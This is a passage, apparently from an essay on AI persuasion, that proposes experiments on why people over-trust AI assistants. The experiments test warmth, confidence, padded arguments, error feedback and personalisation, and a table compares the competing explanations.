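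If belief in the wrong answers kept rising beyond that range, that would be the first good evidence that warmth is a supernormal stimulus for belief. A peak inside the range would be strong evidence against this. Confidence would be harder to test, because saying "I am certain" makes a different claim from saying "I am fairly sure". Maynard proposes related experiments, such as comparing AI-written text with equally fluent human writing, and adding hedges or hesitation to an AI's answers to see whether people believe them less.

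The same method could show why making more claims is so persuasive. Researchers could compare an argument containing 12 relevant claims with a version that adds 25 irrelevant ones. If the padded version persuaded more people, they would be treating the number of claims as a cue, whereas if only relevant additions helped, they would be responding to the argument.

Other questions would take months to answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a warm or a plain assistant for half a year and test each month how readily they accept wrong answers from it. Their belief in its answers might fade, as liking did in the companion trial, or grow, as sadness at parting did.

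Feedback is probably the most useful thing to vary in an experiment. Suppose an assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong, and a user notices one in ten of its mistakes. After 200 answers it has made ten mistakes and she has noticed one, so it seems to her to be 99.5% accurate when it is 95% accurate. The experiment could tell one group of users after each answer whether it was right, and tell another group nothing. It would test whether the first group became more doubtful about the kinds of question the assistant gets wrong. If they just trusted it less on everything, they would have learned less than they needed to.

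To test individual optimisation, half the participants could talk to a system that had learned from their own responses, and half to one that had learned from somebody else's. Any difference between the groups would show the effect of tailoring the system to the individual.

| Account | A stronger cue with the same claims | Months of use | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to exaggerated cues | Belief rises well beyond the human range | Little change | Little change |
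| Maynard's mismatch | An ordinary level is enough, and more may add nothing | Trust improves only if users discover errors | Trust becomes more accurate |
| Better or more arguments | Little effect | Depends on how well the arguments survive scrutiny | Helps where it exposes false claims |
| Individual optimisation | Different people respond to different cues | The effect grows as the system learns | May help, unless the system adapts to it |

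More than one account could be right. For example, mismatch might explain why people trust a chatbot's ordinary answers, while the number of arguments it gives might explain why it changes their politics. Researchers running the experiments can't ethically let people believe false medical advice for six months, so they would have to plant errors about harmless subjects, where people have less reason to be careful.
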